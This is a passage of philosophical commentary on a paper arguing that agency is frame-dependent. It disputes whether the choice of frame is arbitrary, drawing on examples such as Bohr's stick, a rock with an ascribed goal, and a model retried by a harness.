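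For boundaries, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which we may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the choice of causal variables determines which agents a researcher discovers. For goals, they point out that every system fits some goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. For adaptation, they consider a policy that always responds to the same input in the same way. Whether it adapts depends on whether we count any change in output or only a change in the policy. The engineer's chatbot, for example, adjusts to each user while its weights stay fixed.

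The argument about boundaries is strong, and the retry example supports it. It also seems right that a verdict on agency always depends on some choices. But Abel and colleagues call those choices arbitrary, which doesn't follow. Two frames can both be plausible without all frames being equally good. Mechanics predicts the rock's behavior better than a frame in which the rock is trying to convince people that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that frames might be selected by their power to predict or explain, but they leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

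The comparison with physics also suggests a weaker conclusion than theirs. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform, but nobody calls it a matter of taste, because anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other. We can sometimes convert between descriptions of agents too. Someone who knows that the model succeeds 30% of the time, that its attempts are independent and that the harness allows ten of them can calculate that the model and harness together succeed 97% of the time. The engineer and her colleague could draw different boundaries, attribute persistence to different systems, and still agree about everything that either system will do.
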